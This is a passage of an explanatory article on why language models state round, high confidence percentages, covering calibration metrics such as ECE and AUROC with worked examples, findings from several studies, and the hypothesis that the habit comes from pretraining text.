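# Why language models state confidence in round, high percentages

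## What is a stated confidence percentage, and how is it checked?

A stated confidence percentage is the number a language model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Kazakhstan and a confidence between 0 and 100. The model replies "Almaty" and adds "Confidence: 95". The capital moved from Almaty to the city now called Astana in 1997, so the answer is wrong, but a user relying on the 95 would expect it to be right.

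The exchange is invented but ordinary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a similar prompt on short factual questions and found that models from different families consistently stated high confidence in wrong answers. Prompts vary. The one in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for an integer from 0 to 100, explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean, forbids any other output and ends with the word "Confidence:", so the model only has to write the number. Some researchers ask for the answer and the number in one reply, while others ask for the number in a second round.

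Most papers call a stated confidence percentage "verbalized confidence". The idea goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). Lin, Hilton and Evans wanted a measure of uncertainty that works for any system that outputs language, including systems whose internals nobody outside the company can read. Other software now relies on the number too. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) lists some of its uses: deciding when a model should decline to answer, triggering a second attempt, and setting how far a user should trust a reply.

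### The number is text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model produced both "Almaty" and "95" this way. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use $\pi_\theta(c \mid x, r, a)$ for the probability that the model writes confidence $c$ after question $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $a$. No step in this procedure looks up how often the model gets such questions right.

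The stated percentage also depends on how the software picks a token. For example, after "Confidence:" a model might give 95 a probability of 0.4 and 90 a probability of 0.35, with the rest spread over other numbers. Software that always picks the most likely token will write 95, and will do so on every other question where 95 is even slightly ahead. The reader can't tell from the answer that 90 was almost as likely.

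A model's written confidence percentage can carry real information about whether its answer is correct, even if the model uses few different numbers. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 arithmetic answers, each labelled with the model's own success rate on that type of problem. The percentages it then wrote stayed moderately calibrated on unfamiliar types of arithmetic. Their results also suggested that the model would write a figure such as 96% only if that exact token had appeared in its training examples. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, concludes that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. That claim is too general, because a model's answers are also generated text and are often correct.

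Token probability is a different quantity, which researchers read from the model's output distribution without asking the model anything. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If "Almaty" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.72. This measures how expected the wording is at that point in the text, and expected wording can be false. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits its neighbours. Token probability also varies with the preceding text, so it isn't a fixed standard for checking the stated number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers from five open models the same and changed only the text before them. The average token score (a geometric mean, which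 removes the effect of answer length) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

### Where a habit could enter

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage could affect which confidence percentages it tends to state. The first stage produces a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If people in that text often say they are "90% sure" and almost never say "37% sure", the base model will reproduce that pattern. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues the training on example responses so that the model answers a question, whereas a base model might continue it with more questions.

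Preference tuning then moves the model toward responses that people like better. In the usual arrangement, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss for one comparison (they average it over the whole dataset):

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big).$$

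Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $y_c$ the response people chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

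That formula does not include correctness. Correctness matters only to the extent that people prefer correct responses, and they may also prefer assured ones. Preference tuning is therefore a possible cause of high stated confidence, but showing this requires evidence, such as a comparison of the same model before and after each training stage. A habit that the base model already shows cannot come from preference tuning, although later training may still strengthen it.

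Many older findings on this point concern token probability, so they need care. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that the token probabilities of a preference-tuned model looked badly miscalibrated, and that flattening the whole output distribution by a constant factor largely corrected them on several tasks. That result does not show what the same model would have written after "Confidence:".

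### Scoring ten answers

Checking stated confidence requires many answers, each marked right or wrong. One wrong answer at 95% doesn't show that the stated confidence is unreliable, since even a perfectly reliable 95% should be wrong one time in twenty. The standard is calibration, which means that a share $p$ of the answers given with confidence $p$ should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, of which 80 should be correct.

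Real samples seldom hold enough answers at each exact value, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. The best possible value is zero.

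Take an invented quiz player, Anna, who writes down her exact probability of being right on each of ten questions.

| Answer | Anna's confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | yes |
| 2 | 96 | yes |
| 3 | 77 | yes |
| 4 | 76 | yes |
| 5 | 74 | no |
| 6 | 73 | yes |
| 7 | 47 | no |
| 8 | 46 | yes |
| 9 | 44 | no |
| 10 | 43 | no |

Her answers fall into three of the ten bins. The two in the nineties have a mean confidence of 0.965 and are both right, a gap of 0.035. The four in the seventies average 0.75, and three of the four are right, so the gap is zero. The four in the forties average 0.45 with one right, a gap of 0.20. Weighted by bin size,

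$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times 0.035 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.087.$$

Almost all of this total comes from the lowest group, and one more correct answer there would have cut it to 0.027. Ten answers are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, though they are enough to show the arithmetic.

Researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The treatment of ties matters a good deal when most answers have the same few confidence values. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

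Anna has six correct and four wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Answers 1 to 4 have higher confidence than all four wrong answers, which gives 16 pairs. Answer 6, at 73, is below the wrong answer at 74 but above the other three, which adds three pairs. Answer 8, at 46, is above only the wrong answers at 44 and 43, which adds two. The total is 21 of 24, an AUROC of 0.875. Adding the same amount to all her numbers would not change this score, because it depends only on their order.

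Published values for language models vary widely. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found an average of 0.627 for GPT-4 over eight datasets, not far above guessing. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports 0.956 for a DeepSeek model on 99 trivia questions. This suggests that stated confidence can be informative, although the model answered about 90 of the questions correctly, so the figure depends on only about nine wrong answers.

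Developers seldom publish either score. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Rounding and the ceiling effect

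If Anna keeps her probabilities but rounds each to the nearest five before writing it down, her 97 and 96 become 95, the four numbers in the seventies become 75, and the four in the forties become 45. Her ECE rises from 0.087 to 0.090. Her AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.833 because some pairs she used to rank now tie. Rounding here means a preference for multiples of five or ten among the values on the scale.

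Ben gives the same ten answers and writes 95 beside every one. All his answers land in one bin, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.6, so his ECE is 0.35. Every pair ties, and his AUROC is exactly 0.5. Ben shows the ceiling effect in its purest form: his reports crowd at the top of the scale whether the answer is right or wrong. (Had he written 60 ten times, his ECE would have been zero and his AUROC still 0.5, which is why researchers need both scores.)

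The difference in cost holds well beyond these ten answers. Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and somebody reports $q$. Score the report by its squared distance from the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong; the average of this over many answers is the Brier score. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reported number, and the second is the penalty for reporting something other than $p$. Rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most 2.5 points, so the penalty is at most $0.025^2$, or 0.000625. Ben's 95 on a question where the true chance is 45% has a penalty of 0.25, four hundred times as much. If Anna's original probabilities are right, her average penalty per answer from rounding is 0.00025, and Ben's from his habit is 0.116.

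The two effects are easy to confuse in data because 95 is both round and high. Dai and Wang measure rounding by the share of reports that are multiples of five, which gives both Anna and Ben a score of 100%. A third player who wrote 93, 96, 97 and 94 in no particular order would score zero but be as uninformative as Ben. High numbers alone do not show a problem either, since someone who gets 95% of a quiz right should write 95 often. Anna and Ben can be distinguished by the confidence they stated on their wrong answers, since Anna wrote 75, 45, 45 and 45 on hers, while Ben wrote 95 on all of his.

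Real models show some of both habits. In Dai and Wang's tests, a model's three most frequent values covered between 78% and 92% of its reports, and in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 reports were 90 or higher. Anyone who relies on these numbers needs to know whether the models are more like Anna or Ben. A program that receives Anna's rounded reports can still send her 45s to a human for checking, but it can't use Ben's reports to choose which answers to send.

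## Which percentages do models give, and how often?

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to state their confidence in each answer on eight sets of questions ranging from arithmetic to law. Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Accuracy varied far more between models than stated confidence did. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3 had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.83. Since its stated confidence was high, this means it solved at most about one problem in six.

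GPT-4 did much better when the prompt told it to reason step by step, solving 93.6% of the GSM8K problems. It stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but the confidence scores could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists how often models gave each confidence value. LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, answered 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. It gave 0.8 on 955 questions and 0.7 on another 221, which together make up 96% of its reports. Only five reports were higher than 0.8. The software sampled each token according to the model's probabilities, so always choosing the most likely token can't explain the concentration.

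The researchers also had LLaMA-2-70B-chat express its confidence in phrases such as "Highly Likely", and converted each phrase to a number. Of the 1,221 reports, 1,172 (96%) came out at 0.9. Accuracy hardly changed (70.7% with numbers, 70.1% with words), but ECE rose from 0.069 to 0.189, mostly because the most common value was now further above the accuracy. The number 0.9 is partly the researchers' choice, since it comes from a list of how people understand probability words, but the model chose which phrases to use. It therefore had a default under each prompt, 0.8 with numbers and 0.9 with words.

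### Six models on three tests

Dai and Wang provide the fullest recent measurements. They used the same prompt to ask six models from 2025 and 2026 for their confidence as an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The questions were 1,000 from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects; 1,319 from GSM8K; and 817 from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The software always chose the most likely next token.

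| Model | Dominant value | Share of reports (%) | Share of top three values (%) | Distinct values used | Correct at the dominant value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1 | 85.3 | 21 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 17 | 79 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6 | 78.2 | 28 | 79 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9 | 81.5 | 24 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2 | 88.6 | 19 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8 | 90.3 | 15 | 71 |

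Depending on the model, 89% to 97% of confidence reports were multiples of five, compared with the 21% expected if a model used all 101 values from 0 to 100 equally often. Random sampling, in which the software draws tokens according to their probabilities, reduces this rounding only a little. On MMLU, it lowered GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five from 94.2% to 88.1%.

The reports are also very high. Dai and Wang found that the middle 90% of reports spans between 7 and 12 points out of 100. The dominant value must lie within that range, so for all six models, no more than about one report in twenty can have been below roughly 80.

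Some of the paper's summary figures do not match its results for the separate tests. GPT-5.2's three most frequent values cover 83.2%, 85.8% and 81.5% of reports on the three tests. These average 83.5%, but the summary figure is 85.3%. For all six models, the summary accuracy is about two to four points higher than the average over the tests. GPT-5.2's 78% accuracy on GSM8K is also strange, because GPT-4 had reached 93.6% on the same kind of problem years before GPT-5.2 was released.

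The AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot be right if the other figures are. With 78% accuracy overall, and 79% accuracy on the 68.4% of answers marked 100, about 69% of its correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones carry a 100. Suppose the remaining reports rank right above wrong perfectly. AUROC could then be at most

$$1 - 0.65 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{0.69}{2}\right) \approx 0.57,$$

or about 0.62 with the lower accuracy from the separate tests. These problems do not affect the basic finding about concentration. Each model had the same dominant value on all three tests, and no model's top three values covered less than 76% of its reports on any of them. The accuracy figures deserve more caution, especially those for GSM8K.

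Other studies found similar concentration with different models and tasks. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct values in one sentiment classification test and wrote 95 more than half the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, the three most common values often covered 70% to 90% of responses. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) used the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ to count how many distinct acceptance levels a user could get by setting a cut-off on stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini had seven and GPT-5-nano had one, so a cut-off on GPT-5-nano's confidence would accept either all its answers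 or none.

### A prediction made in advance

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) predicted that, averaged over seven small open models, more than 60% of confidence reports would be 95 or higher. Cacioli registered the hypotheses publicly before running the main experiment, so the thresholds could not have been chosen to fit its results.

The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. Each answered 524 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions without answer options, and the prompt asked for a percentage from 0 to 100 after the answer. On average, 91.7% of the percentages they gave were 95 or higher, and this share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models.

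Some replies contained no usable number, more often when the answer was correct (18.8%) than when it was wrong (10.1%). Because this could have biased the result, Cacioli did a second count that included those replies and treated them as showing no variation, which gave 92.7%.

The experiment used one short prompt, one type of question and compressed versions of the models that run on a home computer. It shows what small models do by default when someone asks for a percentage in the plainest way. (Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, which led to a different kind of failure.)

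### Do easy questions explain the pattern?

Many of the standard tests are easy for current models, so some of the high reports are surely justified. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives an example from a small company study in which models read values off images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean stated confidence was 97.9, and it got 97.1% of the items right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean confidence was almost the same, at 97.8, but it got only 84.3% right. Each model answered just 102 items, built from 34 underlying questions.

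Accuracy also limits how often a calibrated model can report high confidence. If answers marked 95 or higher are right at least 95% of the time, a model with accuracy $a$ can mark at most a share $a/0.95$ of its answers that high, because it has too few correct answers to support more. Cacioli's models got between 59% and 76% of the trivia questions right, so the limit is 62% for the weakest and 80% for the best. The average share of answers marked 95 or higher was 91.7%, above even the best model's limit. Even if every report under 95 had been zero, the average stated confidence would have been at least 87.

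Dai and Wang's results allow a more direct check using only the answers given a model's most common confidence value. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it marked 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it marked 100, although the prompt had defined 100 as absolute certainty. If a grading fault explains the odd GSM8K scores, these averages are too low. But on the other two tests, Gemini's answers marked 100 were still right only 83% of the time (MMLU) and 75% of the time (TruthfulQA).

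Gemini's answers marked 100% were also not much more accurate than its others. It was right on 78% of all its answers, so it must have been right on about 76% of those it marked below 100%. Calculated from the accuracies on the separate tests, that figure would be 69%. A user who accepted only the answers marked 100% would have gained about 1 to 3 points of accuracy over accepting everything, and discarded almost a third of the answers.

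In these data, models state barely lower confidence on harder questions, though they should. Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% on MMLU to 70% on TruthfulQA, while its share of 100s rose slightly, from 66.1% to 69.8%. The other five models were 9 to 14 points less accurate on TruthfulQA and gave their most common value slightly more often. The changes in accuracy and confidence differ even more in Zhang and colleagues' counts. LLaMA-2-70B-chat's accuracy fell 27 points, from 70.7% on CommonsenseQA to 43.5% on TruthfulQA, while its mean stated confidence, calculated from the counts, fell from 0.77 to 0.75.

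Easy questions can therefore make a fixed habit look well calibrated, as they did for GPT-4 on GSM8K, but they don't explain the habit. TruthfulQA is a special case because its questions invite false beliefs that many people hold with confidence, so a model could answer wrongly without anything in its processing marking the answer as doubtful. But MMLU isn't designed that way, and LLaMA-2-70B-chat did no better on it. When it answered in words, 97% of its reports came out at 0.9 and 52% of its answers were correct.

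### Model size, task and prompt

Across the three sizes of LLaMA 2, larger models don't tend to use more of the scale than smaller ones. The table gives the percentage of reports at exactly 0.8, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' counts.

| LLaMA-2-chat | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (school science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 60 | 57 | 68 | 50 |
| 13 billion | 70 | 61 | 73 | 45 |
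| 70 billion | 78 | 67 | 71 | 50 |

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU the concentration grows with model size, and on the other two tests it stays about the same. The largest model was also more accurate, so its ECE improved on all four tests, even where its reports became more uniform. Part of that improvement came from accuracy rising toward the 0.8 the model was already reporting, so better ECE alone doesn't show that the larger model judges its own answers better.

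In Dai and Wang's two pairs of related models, by contrast, the larger model was slightly less concentrated on a single value. Qwen3-235B gave its most common value on 51.2% of questions, compared with 55.8% for the smaller Qwen3-30B. Both LLaMA-4 models favour 90, while the two Qwen3 models favour 95 and 100. Cacioli mentions other work that found graded confidence in Gemma 3 27B, which is three times the size of the largest model he tested. Size probably matters somewhat, but no study here varies size alone.

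The wording of the request can matter more than model size or task. Asking for words instead of numbers raised the confidence that LLaMA-2-70B-chat reported, but lowered it for the model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026). That study put the model in situations where it had no basis for certainty and asked about its confidence in several ways. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it had to choose a number, where 5 meant certain, but in only 14% when it could answer in words. Words don't always produce more caution than numbers, and a distribution measured with one prompt shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

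### How rare are reports below 50?

Whether a low percentage is sensible depends on the type of question. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives its own answer a 30% chance should have given the other answer. With four or five options, the best guess can easily have a 30% chance, and on an open trivia question it can have a 5% chance. Most of the tests above use questions where low percentages can be sensible.

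The models rarely reported confidence below 0.5. Across the four tests in the table, LLaMA-2-70B-chat did so in 63 of its 4,928 numerical reports (1.3%). On TruthfulQA, where it got more than half the questions wrong, it did so in 18 of 807. The smaller versions went below 0.5 somewhat more often, on 5% to 6% of questions, though they were also wrong more often.

In Cacioli's test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b each gave more than 500 answers and never stated a confidence below 50. The other five models occasionally did, but they still stated 50 or more for between 95% and 99% of their wrong answers. A program that sent every answer with a confidence below 50 to a human would have caught at most one error in twenty.

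Models do report low confidence when the question makes plain that they can't know the answer or will probably fail. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) included such questions, and the fifteen models mostly reported 25% confidence on them, the value the benchmark treats as "I don't know". They were right far more often than that. The models separated these questions from others but mostly gave them the same low number, so 25% was a default too.

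Models state even lower percentages on research-level mathematics. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models wrote proofs for 398 problems in theoretical computer science and stated a confidence with each proof. An automatic checker accepted only about 2% of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.8, and the model's calibration error was also about 2 points. Mean confidence can't differ from the acceptance rate by more than the calibration error, so Claude's must have been below 5%. The checker accepted between 10% and 18% of the proofs by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same reasoning puts their mean confidence below 30%. Claude would have scored just as well by stating 2% every time, so its small error doesn't show that it could pick out its rare good proofs, as *TCSAlgBench* points out.

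Models can state probabilities of 50% or more even for very hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model state the probability that it could settle each of a set of open conjectures in geometry. The mean was 61.7% on the 87 conjectures analyzed, of which the model settled nine, or 10.3%. Almost half of the stated probabilities were in the fifties, none was lower, and only one was 90 or more, so the numbers were well below those in trivia tests. (The 87 conjectures were chosen from a full set of 100, which may have removed some lower values.) The higher numbers were somewhat informative, since the model settled 5% of the conjectures it had put in the fifties and three of the eight it had put in the eighties.

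### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest evidence shows that not all models now report confidence mostly near the top of the scale. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents used four decades of satellite imagery to answer questions about how land had changed, and reported a confidence between 0 and 1 with each conclusion. The models differed greatly in how often they reported 0.9 or more.

| Model | Reports of 0.9 or more (%) | Correct among those (%) |
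|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 9.7 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7 | 100 |

Gemini 3 Flash fits the older pattern, but the Claude models do not. Opus 5.5 had a mean confidence of 0.72 on its correct conclusions and 0.57 on its wrong ones. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, averaged 0.59 and 0.47, so many of its reports must have been below 0.5. The Claude models' stated confidence was too low. On questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data, Opus 5.5 was right 94.2% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.71.

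All the models also reported lower confidence on questions that required reading a map, where they made more mistakes. The drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. For Haiku 5.5, confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.45 as accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. That drop is much closer to what a user would want than LLaMA-2-70B-chat's two-point change on TruthfulQA.

It isn't clear how far this result extends. The same Claude models might still write 95 after a trivia question, because a model that recalls a fact has less to base a number on than an agent that has just measured something in an image. Sánchez's chart test is slight evidence that the result does extend to other tasks, since Claude Fable 5 was also underconfident there, with a mean of 89.3 and 97.1% of items correct. The *EarthRecord* figures are shares and averages, which show a weaker ceiling effect but not whether the models still prefer multiples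 of five.

There seems to be no published count of the confidence values that these newer models state on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Such a count would be useful because the questions have definite answers, and a model that habitually states 95% would have little chance of being right that often on such hard questions.

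## Does the habit of round numbers come from pretraining text?

People who put a number on their confidence usually choose a round one, saying "I'm 90% sure" rather than "I'm 83% sure". They rarely say "I'm 30% sure", probably because people that doubtful tend to say "no idea" instead. According to the imitation hypothesis, language models learn these frequencies in pretraining and reproduce them when asked for a confidence percentage.

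Ordinary pretraining could produce this effect. A base model's loss is lowest when the probability it gives to each next token matches how often that token comes next in similar text. If nothing else in the context helps to predict the number $c$ in "I'm $c$% sure", the model's probability for it should approach

$$p(c) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{“}c\%\text{ sure”})}{\sum_{k}\text{count}(\text{“}k\%\text{ sure”})}.$$

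Suppose a corpus contains "90% sure" 500 times, "80% sure" 300 times, "95% sure" 190 times and "83% sure" 10 times. A model trained on it would learn probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01 for these numbers. Software that always picks the most likely token would then write 90 every time, although only half of the phrases in the corpus use it.

Xiong and colleagues suggested that imitation might explain the multiples of five between 80% and 100% in their results. They did not test this, relying instead on an earlier study of training text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* made much the same claim three years later, also without a test. The argument therefore depends mostly on the earlier study.

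### Percentages in a training corpus

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted percentages in a million samples from the Pile, a public pretraining dataset. They found large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%, and peaks at the other multiples of five.

The count covers every kind of percentage. Zhou and colleagues mention "100% organic", computer code and the phrase "95% confidence interval" as likely contributors. The count shows that round percentages are common in text, but not which numbers people choose when they say how sure they are.

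The researchers also read more than 500 uses of "100%", removed code, and sampled 50 uses from question posts and 50 from answer posts. Only 3 of these 100 expressed complete certainty, as in "I'm 100% sure that". Another 44 were negations, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". In this sample, people used "100%" to express doubt about seven times as often as to express certainty.

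Some models state 100% confidence more often than any other value. Simple imitation of pretraining text doesn't easily explain this if people often write "not 100% sure". The habit could still come from pretraining if models learn that "100" often appears near "sure" and then answer prompts that accept only a number, so they can't include the "not". Nobody has shown that this happens.

The words people use also fit poorly with the idea that models express high confidence because they imitate human writing. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The table gives uses per million words.

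| Expressions | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("I'm sure", "I know", "it must be") | 280 | 104 |
| Doubt ("I think", "it could be", "maybe it's") | 222 | 436 |

The difference in the first row comes almost entirely from "I know", which people often use for something other than an answer ("I know this is a basic question"). Without that phrase, expressions of certainty are equally common in questions and answers, at about 35 per million words. Expressions of doubt are about twice as common in answers as in questions, even without "I think". People who answer questions on these sites express doubt roughly four times as often as certainty, so a chatbot that copied them would hedge often.

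### What a percentage in the prompt does to the answer

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a percentage in the prompt affects the answer that follows. They had the original GPT-3, a base model, complete prompts such as "What is the capital of Belarus? I'm 90% sure it's...". They used seven phrasings, seven percentages from 0 to 100, and 50 questions from each of four trivia datasets.

On TriviaQA, "I'm 90% sure it's" led to a correct answer only 57% of the time. ECE ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 across the results. For comparison, imagine a model that ignores the percentage and is right half the time whatever the prompt says. Its gaps at 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% would be

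$$\frac{0.5+0.4+0.2+0+0.2+0.4+0.5}{7} \approx 0.31$$

on average. If it were almost always right or almost always wrong, the average would be 0.50. GPT-3's calibration was therefore about as poor as if the percentage had told it nothing about how accurate to be.

Accuracy usually peaked when the percentage was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. In 21 of the 28 combinations of phrasing and dataset, the correct answer was less probable after "100%" than after "90%". Accuracy also fell sharply at 0%, which is reasonable, because someone who is 0% sure of an answer believes it is wrong.

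Expressing confidence in words had a similar effect. Averaged over the four datasets, GPT-3 answered 47% of questions correctly after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's". Much of the overall difference came from phrases such as "We realize it's", which presuppose that the answer is true. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, with 82% accuracy after doubt and 79% after certainty.

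Zhou and colleagues suspect that exaggeration in the training text explains the drop at 100%, since people often say "100%" for emphasis. This fits the view that a base model treats "90% sure" as a way of talking that is only loosely connected to being right. However, the researchers supplied the number and the model supplied the answer, which is the reverse of asking a model for its confidence, so the result can't show where a model's own confidence numbers come from.

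### Why people round

People have good reasons to round, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistic research on them. Listeners usually take a round number as approximate and a number such as 52 as exact. Saying "50" for 52 is normally acceptable, but saying "52" for 50 can seem misleading. Speakers also round when they don't know the exact value, and because needless precision can sound pedantic. Confidence estimates are rarely exact, so a person who writes "90%" is following a sensible convention. A model trained to predict text could learn that convention without having any of these reasons to round.

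Models that imitate people should also state 50% often. The Pile has a spike at 50%, and people surveyed about the percent chance of future events often give that answer too, many of them seeming to mean that they don't know. But models seldom state 50%, though there are exceptions, such as the model that judged open geometry conjectures. In general, imitation better explains why the numbers are round than why they are high.

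Models might state high percentages because confident people are overrepresented in pretraining text. Suppose 1,000 people read a trivia question, and 200 are 90% sure of an answer, 300 are 50% sure and 500 are 10% sure. Most say nothing, but the confident ones are more likely to post an answer with a percentage.

| Confidence | Readers | Share who post (%) | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 20 |
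| 50% | 300 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.2 | 1 |

The readers' average confidence is 38%, but the average in the posts is 78%, and 20 of the 27 posts say 90%. A model trained on these posts would learn to write 90 most of the time. It would also have to answer questions that a person would have left unanswered, so it would make more mistakes than the people whose numbers it copied. Selection could therefore explain both high stated confidence and overconfidence.

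The Stack Exchange counts seem to contradict this, because people there post many doubtful answers. But they may express doubt in words and use numbers only when they are nearly certain. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words, although listeners tend to prefer numbers, which is compatible with this explanation. Counts of phrases such as "40% sure" and "90% sure" are much more direct evidence on this question than counts of all percentages.

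It is harder to explain by selection why models differ so much in how high their numbers are. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, expect the pretraining data of different models to overlap heavily because the amount of natural text online is limited. If that text determined how high stated confidence is, models should be similarly confident. Yet LLaMA-2-70B-chat favoured 0.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 rarely went as high as 0.9 on satellite images.

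Models differ much less in how often they round than in how high their stated confidence is. All six models Dai and Wang studied rounded the great majority of their confidence reports. This pattern would fit if rounding came from text the models share, and the level of confidence came from something their developers do differently, such as preference tuning. The comparison is rough because the prompts and tasks also differed, and developers may share tuning practices that could also explain the rounding.

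### Are round numbers simply frequent tokens?

A simpler version of the imitation hypothesis is that models may favour round numbers whenever they write a number, whatever the context, because round numbers are frequent in text. Ansari (2026) provides a good test of this in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which asked models for a random integer between 1 and $N$, with $N$ from 5 to 100.

Earlier studies asked the same question many times and counted the answers. Ansari instead calculated the probability that a model would write each integer and then stop. Without the stopping condition, the probability of "1" would include cases in which the model goes on to write "17". This method gives the model's preferences without sampling error. Fifteen open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, gave usable results both as base models and after instruction tuning. Ansari gave the base models two worked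 examples to continue and sent the tuned models the request as a chat message.

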